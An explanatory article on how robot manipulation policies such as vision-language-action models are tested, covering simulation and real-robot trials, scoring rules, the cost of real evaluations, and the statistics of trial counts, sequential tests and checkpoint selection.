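# Testing robot policies before deployment: simulation, sim-to-real transfer and real-world trials

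## What does it mean to test a robot policy?

A robot policy is the program that chooses a robot's movements. It repeatedly takes in sensor readings, usually camera images and joint angles, and returns motor commands until the task ends. Most current policies are neural networks trained on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through a task by remote control. Nobody can tell from reading such a network what it will do in an unfamiliar kitchen, so developers test the policy by running it many times and counting the outcomes.

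Many learned policies do a single task, and a success rate under one fixed protocol is often enough to evaluate them. A generalist policy should do many tasks in many places, following instructions in ordinary language. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *PolaRiS* that the term "generalist" is ill-defined, and they use it only for vision-language-action models, the most common kind. According to *X2Real* (2026), a generalist policy also needs tests on objects, rooms, instruction wordings and robot bodies that its training did not include.

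### From an instruction to a movement

Developers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can, for instance, answer questions about a photograph. They train it further on robot recordings to output movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The model's basic inputs are several camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters processes them, and a smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, turns the result into motor commands.

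A VLA outputs these commands in short runs called action chunks, and the robot often carries out only the first part of a chunk before the policy computes a new one from fresh images. In *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the policy predicts 16 steps at a time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and the robot executes eight of them. The action network starts each chunk from random noise and refines it in four passes. On another simulated benchmark, one chunk took a median of 216 milliseconds. The policy doesn't use new images until it computes the next chunk, so if a cup slips at step two, the commands for steps three to eight stay the same.

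A language model can also control a robot by writing code. In *Code as Policies* (2022), a Google robotics team gave a language model a few example commands with matching code, and the model then wrote programs for new commands. These programs call perception functions (find the cup) and control functions (move the gripper to this point). The program is the policy, and the language model is not involved once the program is running.

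*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared having a model write the whole program beforehand with having it call one ready-made tool at a time, looking at the scene again before choosing the next. Each tool performs a complete motion, such as picking an object up and placing it. Two models with the same tools succeeded in 24% of 50 simulated episodes when they wrote the whole program beforehand, and in 56% of 50 when they decided after each call. A single block-swapping task accounted for half of that gap.

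A test of this kind measures the model together with its connection to the robot. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues found that the same model could perform poorly or well depending on whether it set motor forces directly, wrote a controller or steered a pretrained policy. General-purpose models have improved a good deal since, and in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) one of them matched or beat the best published result on most of twelve benchmarks.

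### One attempt at putting a cup in a rack

A rollout, which many papers call an episode, is one attempt at a task from start to finish, real or simulated. Suppose the instruction is "put the cup in the rack", and the cameras show a cup lying on its side by a sink, with a dish rack half a metre away. The policy receives the images, the joint angles and the instruction, and outputs a chunk of actions that swings the arm towards the cup. The gripper arrives a centimetre off and knocks the cup, which rolls a little and stops with its handle facing the wall.

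The next images therefore show the result of the policy's own error. A capable policy moves the gripper to the cup's new position, while a weaker one closes the fingers where the cup used to be and carries nothing to the rack. This is a closed-loop test because each action changes the policy's next input.

Then someone has to score the result. In a simulator, a few lines of code usually check whether the cup's final position is inside the rack. On a real robot, a person or a vision-language model watching the video usually decides. The rule for success is easy to get wrong. For example, it may be unclear whether a cup leaning on the rim counts. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed rollouts in which about a quarter involved a success condition missing from the instruction or a check that contradicted the instruction.

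### Why recorded data cannot stand in for a rollout

Testing a policy on recorded demonstrations is faster than running rollouts, but it doesn't show how the policy's commands would change what the robot sees next. In this test, some demonstrations are kept out of training, the policy is given their recorded images one by one, and its predicted commands are compared with what the person did. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recalls that researchers in image recognition made great progress with fixed datasets of this sort. In that field, a program's mistakes don't affect the images it is given.

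Comparing a policy's predictions with a recorded demonstration gives no information about whether the policy can recover from its mistakes. If the policy predicts an action that would knock the cup over, the next frame still shows the result of the person's action, with the cup upright. Averaging the error over the whole demonstration adds another distortion. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Critical Interval MSE* that travel between the decisive moments takes up a large part of a demonstration and could follow many different paths, while the grasp that determines the outcome is brief. A policy can therefore have a large average error and still pick up the cup, or a small one and miss it.

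*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) shows that a policy can have low error on recorded data and still fail on a real robot. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm dropping a ball into a basket, then compared their errors on held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 real rollouts. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of its rollouts, the arm never left its resting position. Demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moves. When Cowling cut the idle moments from the start of the training recordings, matched versions of this policy went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, an improvement that the error on recorded data did not predict.

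That reversed ranking is partly an artefact, because Cowling scored this policy on predictions up to 24 steps ahead and another on predictions up to 100, and errors grow with distance into the future. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had nearly equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, and succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts respectively. These results come from one task on one arm, though the mechanism, a policy that never starts, does not depend on the task's balls or baskets.

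Prediction error gives some information about a policy's success. For one of Cowling's policies, counting only rollouts in which the arm moved, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.81, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. Huang and colleagues got −0.61 across 27 policies in simulation, and −0.87 once they restricted the error to the decisive moments and corrected for timing. But among five of those policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the unadjusted error ranked them almost exactly backwards (+0.90). *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) reports almost no correlation (r = 0.08) between the best error on held-out data and a real robot's success at inserting an object it had already picked up. A developer can reasonably use prediction error to catch a broken training run, but it is a poor basis for any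 claim about how often a policy will succeed.

### What a score averages over

One rollout proves little, so testers report averages. The success rate is the share of rollouts that meet the task's stated goal. The progress score is partial credit between 0 and 1 for how far a rollout got. Both fit a single formula, which Jain and colleagues write as an expected value:

R(π) = E[r(e, π)], with e drawn from a distribution D

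Here π is the policy, r is the result of the rollout, and e is one starting situation, which includes the choice of cup, its position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. R is the success rate if r can only be 0 or 1, and the average progress score if r can also fall in between. A real test estimates R from a finite number of rollouts.

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 simulated household tasks, divides each pick-and-place job into a grasp, a hover over the target, a drop and completion, and by default gives equal credit for each. A robot that holds a cup over the rack and never lets go would get 0.5 for progress and 0 for success. The two measures can also rank the difficulty of tasks differently. For π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, success fell from 29.7% on simple tasks to 13.5% on complex ones, while average progress rose from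 0.39 to 0.44, presumably because long tasks offer more partial credit.

A policy's score depends on the distribution D, which is chosen by whoever designs the test. In RoboLab, π0.5 succeeded in 65.7% of rollouts on tasks that involve counting and in 10.0% on tasks that depend on what an object can be used for. At those rates, π0.5 would score about 60% on a benchmark with nine counting tasks for every object-use task, and about 16% if the proportions were reversed.

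Changing the scenes affects the success rate as much as changing the mix of tasks. The ScaleVLA policies scored 96.8% and 98.6% on two of LIBERO's task suites. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects or surroundings in those suites, they averaged 45.1% without retraining. A success rate is almost impossible to interpret without a description of the scenes, objects and instructions used in the test.

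### Better, good enough here, or harmful?

People run these tests to answer three different questions, and an answer to one of them does not supply the others.

Researchers mostly want to know which policy is better. For that they need only a fair comparison, which doesn't require a common set of tasks. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators pick their own tasks and run two policies back to back in the same scene without knowing which is which. RoboArena gathered 612 such comparisons from a network of seven academic institutions, according to *RoboColosseum* (2026), a later related project. The RoboArena evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score and still preferred one, for example because it moved faster. But the better of two policies may still be unreliable, for example dropping every second cup it handles.

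Someone about to install a robot in a particular kitchen needs to know how often the policy will succeed there. Measuring this requires rollouts in that kitchen, or one very like it, with the cups and instructions the robot will encounter there. A ranking pooled over seven institutions is of limited use for this.

The remaining question is how often the policy causes harm, and an ordinary success rule leaves it out. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, give the example of a robot with orders to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can for support. The policy grabs the can, the bottle falls, the can reaches the plate, and the checker records a success. Luo and colleagues therefore score each rollout twice, once for the goal and once for a safety condition, so that

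success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

They also report a violation rate over all rollouts, including failed ones. This rate should be read alongside the success rate, because a policy that never moves the arm will rarely commit a violation.

Policies often complete their tasks unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined simulated rollouts of 18 policies on LIBERO. Fifteen of the policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but between 18% and 28% of their rollouts broke at least one safety limit. Some of the limits are strict. For example, a robot breaks one if it pushes a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres, or tilts a held object past 15 degrees when the task does not require it. The scenes contain no people, so these figures describe rough handling and are not injury rates. Ranking the policies by safety gives a different order from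 ranking them by success. GR00T N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA, but it stayed within the limits in 72.0% of rollouts, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA.

### Where a test can take place

Testers can run a rollout in four kinds of setting. One is a real robot, where the actual motors, cameras and friction determine the outcome, so researchers treat these trials as the standard for judging the other three. Real-robot trials are also slow, and someone has to reset the objects after every attempt.

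A physics simulator uses equations to compute how the arm and the cup move and touch, and it renders the images the cameras would capture. It can repeat the same starting scene thousands of times with little effort, but a policy may behave differently in simulation than on the real robot. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

Testing a policy in a simulated copy of a real scene limits the test to that one place. Jain and colleagues turn short video scans of a room into a simulator scene with the room's shapes and appearance, then use it to run policies trained on real-world images.

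A learned world model is a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands, without hand-written physics. The policy acts on those predictions as if they came from a camera. In the work that *RoboWorld* (2026) builds on, software then scores the resulting video. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) stresses that the predicted scene must follow the robot's commands as well as look realistic. For example, if the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of the cup, the cup in the video must stay on the counter.

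## Why are trials on real robots costly and hard to repeat?

A real robot may need only half a minute to put a cup in a rack, but an operator must first lay the cup on its side in the right spot and check that the rack has not moved. The operator then watches the arm, ready to stop it, scores the result and removes the cup for the next attempt. If the gripper bends a finger on the counter, testing stops until it is repaired. This labour makes real trials expensive, and small differences in how people do this work can change the result.

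### What one trial takes

For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real rollouts on two-armed tabletop stations. To set up each scene, the operator looked at the live camera image laid over a picture of the intended arrangement and moved the objects until the two matched. The overlay treats everything as flat on the table, so tall objects look distorted. Operators still sometimes misplaced an object, used a similar but incorrect one, or left one out. Scenes with many objects, cloth, food or liquid were especially hard to restore, and some actions could not be undone. One task, coring and slicing an apple, took up to three minutes and used up the apple.

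The operator also decides when a rollout is over. At Toyota, operators stopped a rollout only if the robot had succeeded, behaved dangerously, or got stuck for a while. This rule is more generous than a fixed time limit, and it affects the score. When the task was to turn a mug the right way up, policies did better on the real robot than in simulation, where each attempt had a time limit. When the researchers cut the real rollouts off at the same limit, the real success rate fell to a similarly low level.

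Operators scored rollouts by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. A separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts and disagreed with the recorded success in 2.31% of those. Across all the questions, the disagreement was 6.25%. Those rates are low for such repetitive work, but a two-point gap between policies would be no larger than the 2.31% disagreement about success. To maintain the stations, the team calibrated cameras and arms weekly. An upgrade partway through the project also changed the grippers and wrist cameras.

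Suppose a developer wants to compare five policies on ten tasks, with 50 trials of each policy on each task, as at Toyota. If a trial takes three minutes including the reset and scoring, the robot time is

5 policies × 10 tasks × 50 trials × 3 minutes = 7,500 minutes = 125 hours

This is a little over three working weeks for one robot and one operator, assuming nothing breaks. Each policy takes 25 of those hours. *AutoEval* (2025) similarly notes that a comprehensive test of a single checkpoint, a saved version of a policy, can take several days. Repeating the test with unfamiliar objects doubles the total time.

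Three minutes per trial is optimistic if every test needs a new scene. *RoboColosseum*, which tests policies in places such as offices, homes and food courts, hired up to 30 full-time operators. In 41 days they ran 5,699 paired comparisons (11,398 rollouts) and roughly 2,500 further trials on fixed tasks. If all 30 worked throughout, each averaged about 11 trials a day, whereas an operator taking three minutes per trial would complete 160 in eight hours. The robot's own movement can explain very little of the difference, because the time limits on the fixed tabletop tasks were mostly between 20 and 90 seconds.

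### Why the same test gives different answers

A policy acts on camera images, so its input changes if a cup is two centimetres to the left, the afternoon sun is low or someone has bumped the camera. The arm changes too, as its gears develop play, its motors heat up and its calibration (the measured relation between joint readings, cameras and true positions) drifts. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* lists several such hardware factors and argues that they often matter more to the outcome than the algorithm does.

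Two laboratories with the same model of robot are still not running the same test. Even within Toyota's fleet, camera and robot configurations differed meaningfully between stations, and Barreiros and colleagues treated testing a task at a station missing from that task's training data as a separate condition.

Larger hardware changes show how much the rest of the system can affect results. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) ran one object-picking policy on four kinds of robot, changing only the gripper mount and the software that converts hand movements into joint movements. The policy succeeded in 83% of trials on two robots, 79% on a third and 70% on the fourth, which has a short forward reach. One robot worked in different scenes with more objects, so the variation is not due to hardware alone. They also sent the policy to three outside institutions, and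 they describe such trials as a test of system integration as much as of the policy.

The operator is another source of error. Someone who knows which policy is the new one may unintentionally help it by placing the cup more conveniently, waiting a few seconds longer before giving up, or counting a cup leaning on the rim as a success. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommended that researchers state their experimental conditions explicitly, report several measures and describe how policies fail. A full description helps another laboratory approximate a test, but it can't remove a bias the operator never noticed.

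### Blind, randomised trials

In the Toyota protocol, the operator runs each policy once, in random order, from the same starting arrangement before moving to a new one. The operator restores the scene after every rollout and does not know which policy is running.

Suppose afternoon glare lowers any policy's success rate by ten percentage points. If policy A runs in the morning and policy B in the afternoon, the glare alone makes B look ten points worse. If bundles are spread evenly over the day, both policies lose about five points and the difference between them is unaffected. The same applies to slow wear and to a camera that shifts midweek. Blinding keeps the operator's expectations from biasing the results, as long as the policies don't move in recognisably different ways.

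If glare hurts B more than A, randomisation does not help, and the comparison is correct for that room but may be wrong for another. Absolute success rates also depend on the test. The Toyota researchers aimed for tasks on which policies succeed about half the time, because differences are easiest to see at that rate, and they note that a wider range of starting positions would change the rates. They did not account for chance in training. Training the same network twice on the same data can produce policies of different quality, so a method can score higher because of one lucky training run.

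### Automatic resets and scoring

*AutoEval* tries to remove most of the human labour. A vision-language model fine-tuned for this job judges whether each attempt succeeded. A second learned policy then returns the scene to one of the permitted starting states. Conventional code checks for faults and unsafe behaviour, and calls a person when necessary.

This removes the effect of individual operators' patience and mood, but the learned components make mistakes too. If the success classifier accepts a cup leaning on the rim, it may do so every time, and one policy may leave cups there more often than another. The reset policy returns the cup to somewhere within the permitted range, which is a weaker control than Toyota's method of matching each start across policies. Lighting and wear also still vary.

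Automation also limits trials to tasks a robot can undo, so slicing an apple, for example, would still need a person. The easiest tasks to automate reset themselves. A small online service called armnet runs 20 rollouts of a submitted policy on a real pair of low-cost arms, which have to press a green button and then a yellow one. The buttons spring back by themselves and their box registers the result, so nobody has to reset or judge anything.

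### Comparing two policies at a time, in many places

*RoboArena* still relies on human operators but does not try to make scenes alike across its seven universities. Only the two rollouts in each blind pair have to match, and these run back to back, so lighting, calibration and wear have little time to change.

To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 rollouts in total, and averaged the progress scores into a reference ranking. The ranking from pairs alone was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. The comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference uses the same scenes and tasks as the pairs, whereas the conventional test used different ones. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that 17 tasks in a few rooms are a poor sample of what a generalist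 policy should do.

RoboArena does not control which tasks evaluators choose or their reasons for preferring a policy. Because so much varies at once, the data are poorly suited to showing whether, for example, camera angle caused a failure. The study used only one robot setup, built around a Franka arm, and did not test how well the method withstands evaluators who deliberately give false ratings.

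RoboArena gives evaluators one credit for each comparison they run for the network, which they can use for one comparison involving their own policies. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some volunteer teams often failed to finish their assigned evaluations, and the leaderboard now marks policies with few results. Missing evaluations would also bias the ranking if teams were more likely to give up on some policies than on others.

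### Shared robots and paid operators

Another approach is for many developers to send their policies to the same robots. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, describe an online system for this from the company Dexmal and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with a benchmark named Table30. *RoboDojo* (2026) also offers remote testing, and publishes its hardware setup so that others can copy it. Its specification fixes the workspace layout, lighting, reset procedure and the interface through which a policy controls the robot. Sharing a facility removes many of the differences between laboratories, but a high score still reflects performance only in that facility's conditions, a weakness that RoboArena was designed to avoid.

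*RoboColosseum* (not to be confused with RoboColiseum, a simulation platform) uses paid staff to run paired comparisons in varied places. Its founding members include the National University of Singapore and Hugging Face, and it has more than 100 robots. The first study, from September and October 2026, covered 124 sites and four kinds of robot, from a low-cost arm to a walking humanoid. It tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models.

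In the main track, operators compared systems in blind pairs, as in RoboArena, on tasks made up from whatever was at hand. Since some systems will draw easier tasks than others, the ranking estimates difficulty and ability together:

P(policy p succeeds on task t) = σ(θ_p − β_t)

Here θ_p is the policy's ability, β_t is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. When both policies in a pair fail, the model raises its estimate of the task's difficulty. The operators' difficulty ratings, from 1 to 10, provide the starting estimate.

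In 901 direct comparisons with the VLAs, the general-purpose models made more progress in 394, made less in 265, and tied in the rest. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category of task.

The ranking is more repeatable on some robots than on others. The researchers repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For the Franka arm and a two-armed robot, the two rankings matched on the order of about 85% of pairs of systems. For the low-cost SO-101 arm, they matched on 59%, where chance would give 50%. A developer who tested on SO-101 arms at only half of these sites could easily have chosen a different system as the best.

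A second track held the tasks fixed. Each VLA received the same 100 demonstrations per task and then had 25 trials. Operators stopped one policy after a single trial on a drawer task for safety reasons, and the remaining 24 trials were counted as failures. The reported 0% is a sensible penalty, but as a success rate it is based on only one trial. On the Franka arm, π0.5 came last of the five VLAs in the open track and first in this one. The tasks and the starting versions of the networks also differed between the tracks, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one difference.

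Choosing pairs well reduces some of the labour. When the researchers selected the pairs whose outcome would reduce uncertainty most, they needed 400 to 500 comparisons to reach about 90% agreement with the final ranking, against roughly 1,000 when they chose pairs uniformly. According to *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026), the partners also plan to publish every rollout, including the failures. Outsiders could then recheck the scoring but not rerun the scene.

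### The real benchmark, and too little of it

Many roboticists accept these difficulties because a real trial directly tests whether a policy can do a specific task, such as putting a particular cup in a particular rack. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* states that comparing robots on a real task "is the benchmark".

The same essay describes real-world evaluation as slow and extremely expensive. Paxton (2026), in *Some notes on robot evaluations*, quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because getting a clear signal takes so long once models do fairly well. The wait grows as policies improve, since a tester has to watch more successes for every failure. RoboColosseum has pledged 10,000 free hours of evaluation to its academic partners. If those are hours of robot time, they would be enough for 80 of the 125-hour comparisons, shared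 among all the partners.

After finishing the real evaluations in the Toyota study, the researchers found a coding error that had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, even for a well-funded laboratory, so they checked the error's effect in simulation. The difference was small under ordinary conditions, but the corrected policy did better under altered ones. The published real-world results therefore come from policies trained with a known error, and the evidence that it matters little under ordinary conditions comes from simulation. The study used over 47,000 simulated rollouts and 1,800 real ones. When simulated trials outnumber real ones this heavily, it makes sense to use some of the real trials to check how far the simulated ones can be trusted.

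## How many trials does a claim about a policy need?

The number of real trials developers need depends on the claim they want to make. About 20 trials give a rough idea of how often a robot gets a cup into a rack. Showing that a new policy succeeds slightly more often than the old one can take several hundred.

### What 14 successes in 20 trials show

Suppose the robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials. The observed success rate is 70%, but another 20 trials of the same policy might give 12 successes or 17. Statisticians treat each trial as the toss of a biased coin with an unknown probability of success, p. If p stays the same and the trials do not influence one another, the number of successes k in n trials follows the binomial distribution:

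P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

A 95% confidence interval contains the values of p that fit the result reasonably well. A policy with a true success rate of 46% would succeed 14 or more times in 20 trials only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 88% would succeed 14 or fewer times about as rarely. The exact interval therefore runs from about 46% to 88%, so the policy may drop about half the cups or only one in eight. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of 83%.

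Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many trials, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands with several fingers, calculates how many trials are needed when the true rate is near 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. A margin of 20 percentage points either way takes 21 trials, 10 points takes 93, and 5 points takes 381.

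### Telling 70% from 80%

Comparing two policies is harder, because both success rates are uncertain. One trial of a policy with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n trials has variance p(1 − p)/n. The variances of the two policies add up, so the measured gap between them has a standard error of

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The tester also wants good power, meaning a high chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives

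n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For true rates of 70% and 80%, this is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 trials of each policy. At three minutes per trial, the comparison takes 29 hours for a single task. Rates closer to 50% need more trials, and *Physical AI* (2026) gives about 356 per policy for comparing 60% with 70%.

Published experiments are usually much smaller. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 60 trials per setting as typical. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), which uses simulated results to reduce the number of real trials, gives 20 to 40. Of the 113 papers in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 89 report real-robot experiments, and 19 of those don't state the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a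 number per task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common is 10.

If two policies have true success rates of 70% and 80%, a test with 20 trials of each has only about an 11% chance of detecting the difference, and the worse policy will score higher about 18% of the time. With 50 trials per task, as in the Toyota study, the chance of detection rises to about 21%. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota researchers acknowledge that they may have missed small effects and warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

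Small experiments can still detect large differences. By the same formula, distinguishing a 30% success rate from an 80% one takes only about 12 trials of each policy, though the formula is a rough approximation with so few trials. The gains of five or ten points that a new method often brings are much harder to detect. Snyder and colleagues had two generalist policies, Octo and OpenVLA, put a carrot on a plate 100 times each. Octo succeeded in 68% of trials and OpenVLA in 76%, and none of the statistical tests they tried could distinguish the two success rates. If those were the true rates, detecting the difference reliably would take about 500 trials of each policy. The inconclusive result is not evidence that the policies are equally good.

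### Pooling tasks and matching scenes

Averaging over many tasks gives a more precise score than testing on one. With the ten rollouts per task used in RoboLab, Yang and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about 30 points for a single task with a success rate near 50%, but a much smaller one for the average over the benchmark's 120 tasks. Some uncertainty remains even with hundreds of rollouts. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) reports an overall score of 34.6 from 50 recorded rollouts on each of 54 task variants. When the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 324 of these rollouts, six per variant, 95% of the scores fell between 30.7 and 38.5. A gap of two or three points between systems tested with that many rollouts could easily be due to chance.

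Running both policies from the same starting arrangement can also reduce the number of trials needed. A pair of trials in which both succeed or both fail gives no information about which policy is better, so the number needed depends on how often the policies disagree. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that telling a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes 93 trials of each policy in separate scenes (186 in total), but 57 matched pairs (114 trials) if the policies disagree in 30% of them. The 30% is an assumption, and pairing no longer reduces the number of trials if the policies disagree in half the pairs.

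### Looking at the results before the end

Because robot trials finish one at a time, testers can check the results as they go and stop once the new policy is clearly ahead. With an ordinary significance test, this raises the false-positive rate. The 5% error rate applies to a single analysis after a number of trials fixed in advance. Each extra analysis makes it more likely that a significant gap will appear by chance, and the tester stops when one does. With five evenly spaced analyses, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Running 20 more trials because the first 20 were inconclusive, then repeating the same test, causes the same problem.

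A sequential test lets a tester check the results repeatedly by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Snyder and colleagues developed one called STEP for trials that either succeed or fail. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an overall error rate in advance. A computer then works out, for every possible pair of success counts after every round, whether to stop and name a winner or continue. These rules keep the total chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better, across all rounds, within the chosen error rate. If the trials run out first, the test gives no verdict.

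Snyder and colleagues replayed recorded trials to see when STEP would have stopped. In one real-world experiment, a robot folded a towel using two checkpoints from the same training run. One checkpoint succeeded in 56% of its 50 trials and the other in 92%. STEP needed 19 trials of each when the maximum was 50, and 23 when it was 500. With a difference this large, allowing for an experiment ten times as long added only four trials per checkpoint.

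The paper reports that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests. In a simulated comparison on three tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, while two other methods needed 554 and 578. The full experiment had 1,500 trials per policy, so STEP used 74% fewer than running them all. A tester who knew the performance gaps between the policies beforehand could have planned a smaller experiment with a fixed number of trials, but testers seldom know those gaps.

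Stopping a test early also makes the usual confidence interval around a policy's success rate invalid, because the policy is more likely to be ahead by luck at the moment the test stops. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends using a confidence sequence instead, an interval that remains valid whenever the tester stops.

### What partial credit adds

Because progress scores distinguish between failed rollouts, they can settle a comparison sooner. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test for them, N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

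X_new = X_old × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

Here r₁ and r₀ are the progress scores of the new and old policies, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1, set using earlier results. With ξ at 0.5 and scores of 0.8 and 0.2, X grows by a factor of 1.3. Under the test, the new policy counts as better once X reaches 20, which would take 12 such pairs in a row.

The threshold of 20 comes from the 5% error limit. If the new policy is no better, each step is like a fair or losing bet, and a gambler who makes only such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. This holds however often the gambler checks the balance, so the tester can check the results after every trial.

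Snyder and colleagues applied the test to the Toyota recordings of 500 rollouts across five long real-world tasks. STEP, using success or failure, needed 376 rollouts, and N-SCORE, using progress scores, needed 286. On the apple-slicing task, 50 trials per policy were too few to tell the policies apart by success, but 29 were enough by progress. An older sequential method needed only 260 rollouts with the same progress scores, so the reduction comes mainly from using progress scores and not from N-SCORE itself.

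Scoring partial progress gives a faster answer, but it doesn't measure how often a policy completes the task. One policy can make more progress on average than another and still complete fewer tasks, so testers still need success rates to claim that one finishes the job more often. Progress scores also depend on how much credit each step earns, so testers should set the scoring before they see any rollouts.

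### Reporting the best of many checkpoints

Developers often test several checkpoints from a training run and publish the best result. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70%, and each gets 20 trials. The best score will average about 17 out of 20, or 85%. Even if every trial is run correctly, the published number is 15 points too high because the developer has selected the luckiest checkpoint.

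Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing a checkpoint with one set of trials and reporting its score on another. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), a case study of a compressed VLA, the chosen checkpoint succeeded in 24 of 36 trials on the scenes used to select it and 18 of 36 on new ones. Luck may not explain the whole drop, since the policy had also trained on rollouts from the selection scenes. A neighbouring checkpoint succeeded in 21 trials on the new scenes, but the researchers still reported the 18, because switching after seeing the results would have brought the bias back.

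Using separate trials to select a checkpoint takes more work, and some researchers skip them. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handling cables, selects checkpoints on the evaluation rollouts themselves and describes the resulting figures as optimistic. *RACE* (2026) proposes ranking checkpoints on recorded demonstrations first, so that only a few need testing on the robot. The chosen checkpoint's final score should still come from new trials.

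Comparing many policies creates a similar problem. Five policies form ten pairs, and if all five are equally good, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one false difference. The Toyota researchers divide the 5% among the pairs, which would mean testing each of the ten at 0.5%. At that level, telling a 70% success rate from an 80% one takes about 490 trials instead of 290. They do not also correct for testing many tasks, so a long list of results is likely to include an occasional false difference.

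### Trials that share a scene or a day

All these numbers assume independent trials. If a tester runs ten trials with the same cup in the same place, they share whatever makes that scene easy or hard, and they reveal less than ten trials in ten scenes. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, separate the two sources of uncertainty:

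Variance of the average score = (σ² + B/J) / K

K is the number of scenes, and J is the number of attempts in each. σ² measures how much the true success rate varies between scenes, and B measures the randomness of repeated attempts in one scene. More attempts per scene reduce only the second term, so the variance can't fall below σ²/K however many a tester runs.

Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in half of all kitchens and 50% in the other half. Then σ² is 0.04 and B is 0.17. One trial in each of 100 kitchens gives a margin of about 9 points around the average of 70%. Ten trials in each of ten kitchens give a margin of about 15 points, the same as 37 independent trials would give. Thousands more trials in those ten kitchens would still leave a margin of about 12 points.

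The same applies to objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that five trials on each of 20 unfamiliar objects give a margin of error of about 20 points for a claim about unfamiliar objects in general, and that reducing it to 10 points takes about 93 objects. Of the 40 papers in the survey that state how many unseen objects they used, half used ten or fewer. The towel-folding experiment that demonstrated STEP tested each checkpoint ten times from each of only five starting arrangements. Those 50 trials are good evidence about the five arrangements but much weaker evidence about towels in general.

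Reusing scenes is less of a problem when comparing two policies, because difficulty that affects both equally cancels out. Gläßer and colleagues also point out that developers may adapt their systems to a known test set, and therefore suggest testing systems on some shared scenes and drawing the rest at random.

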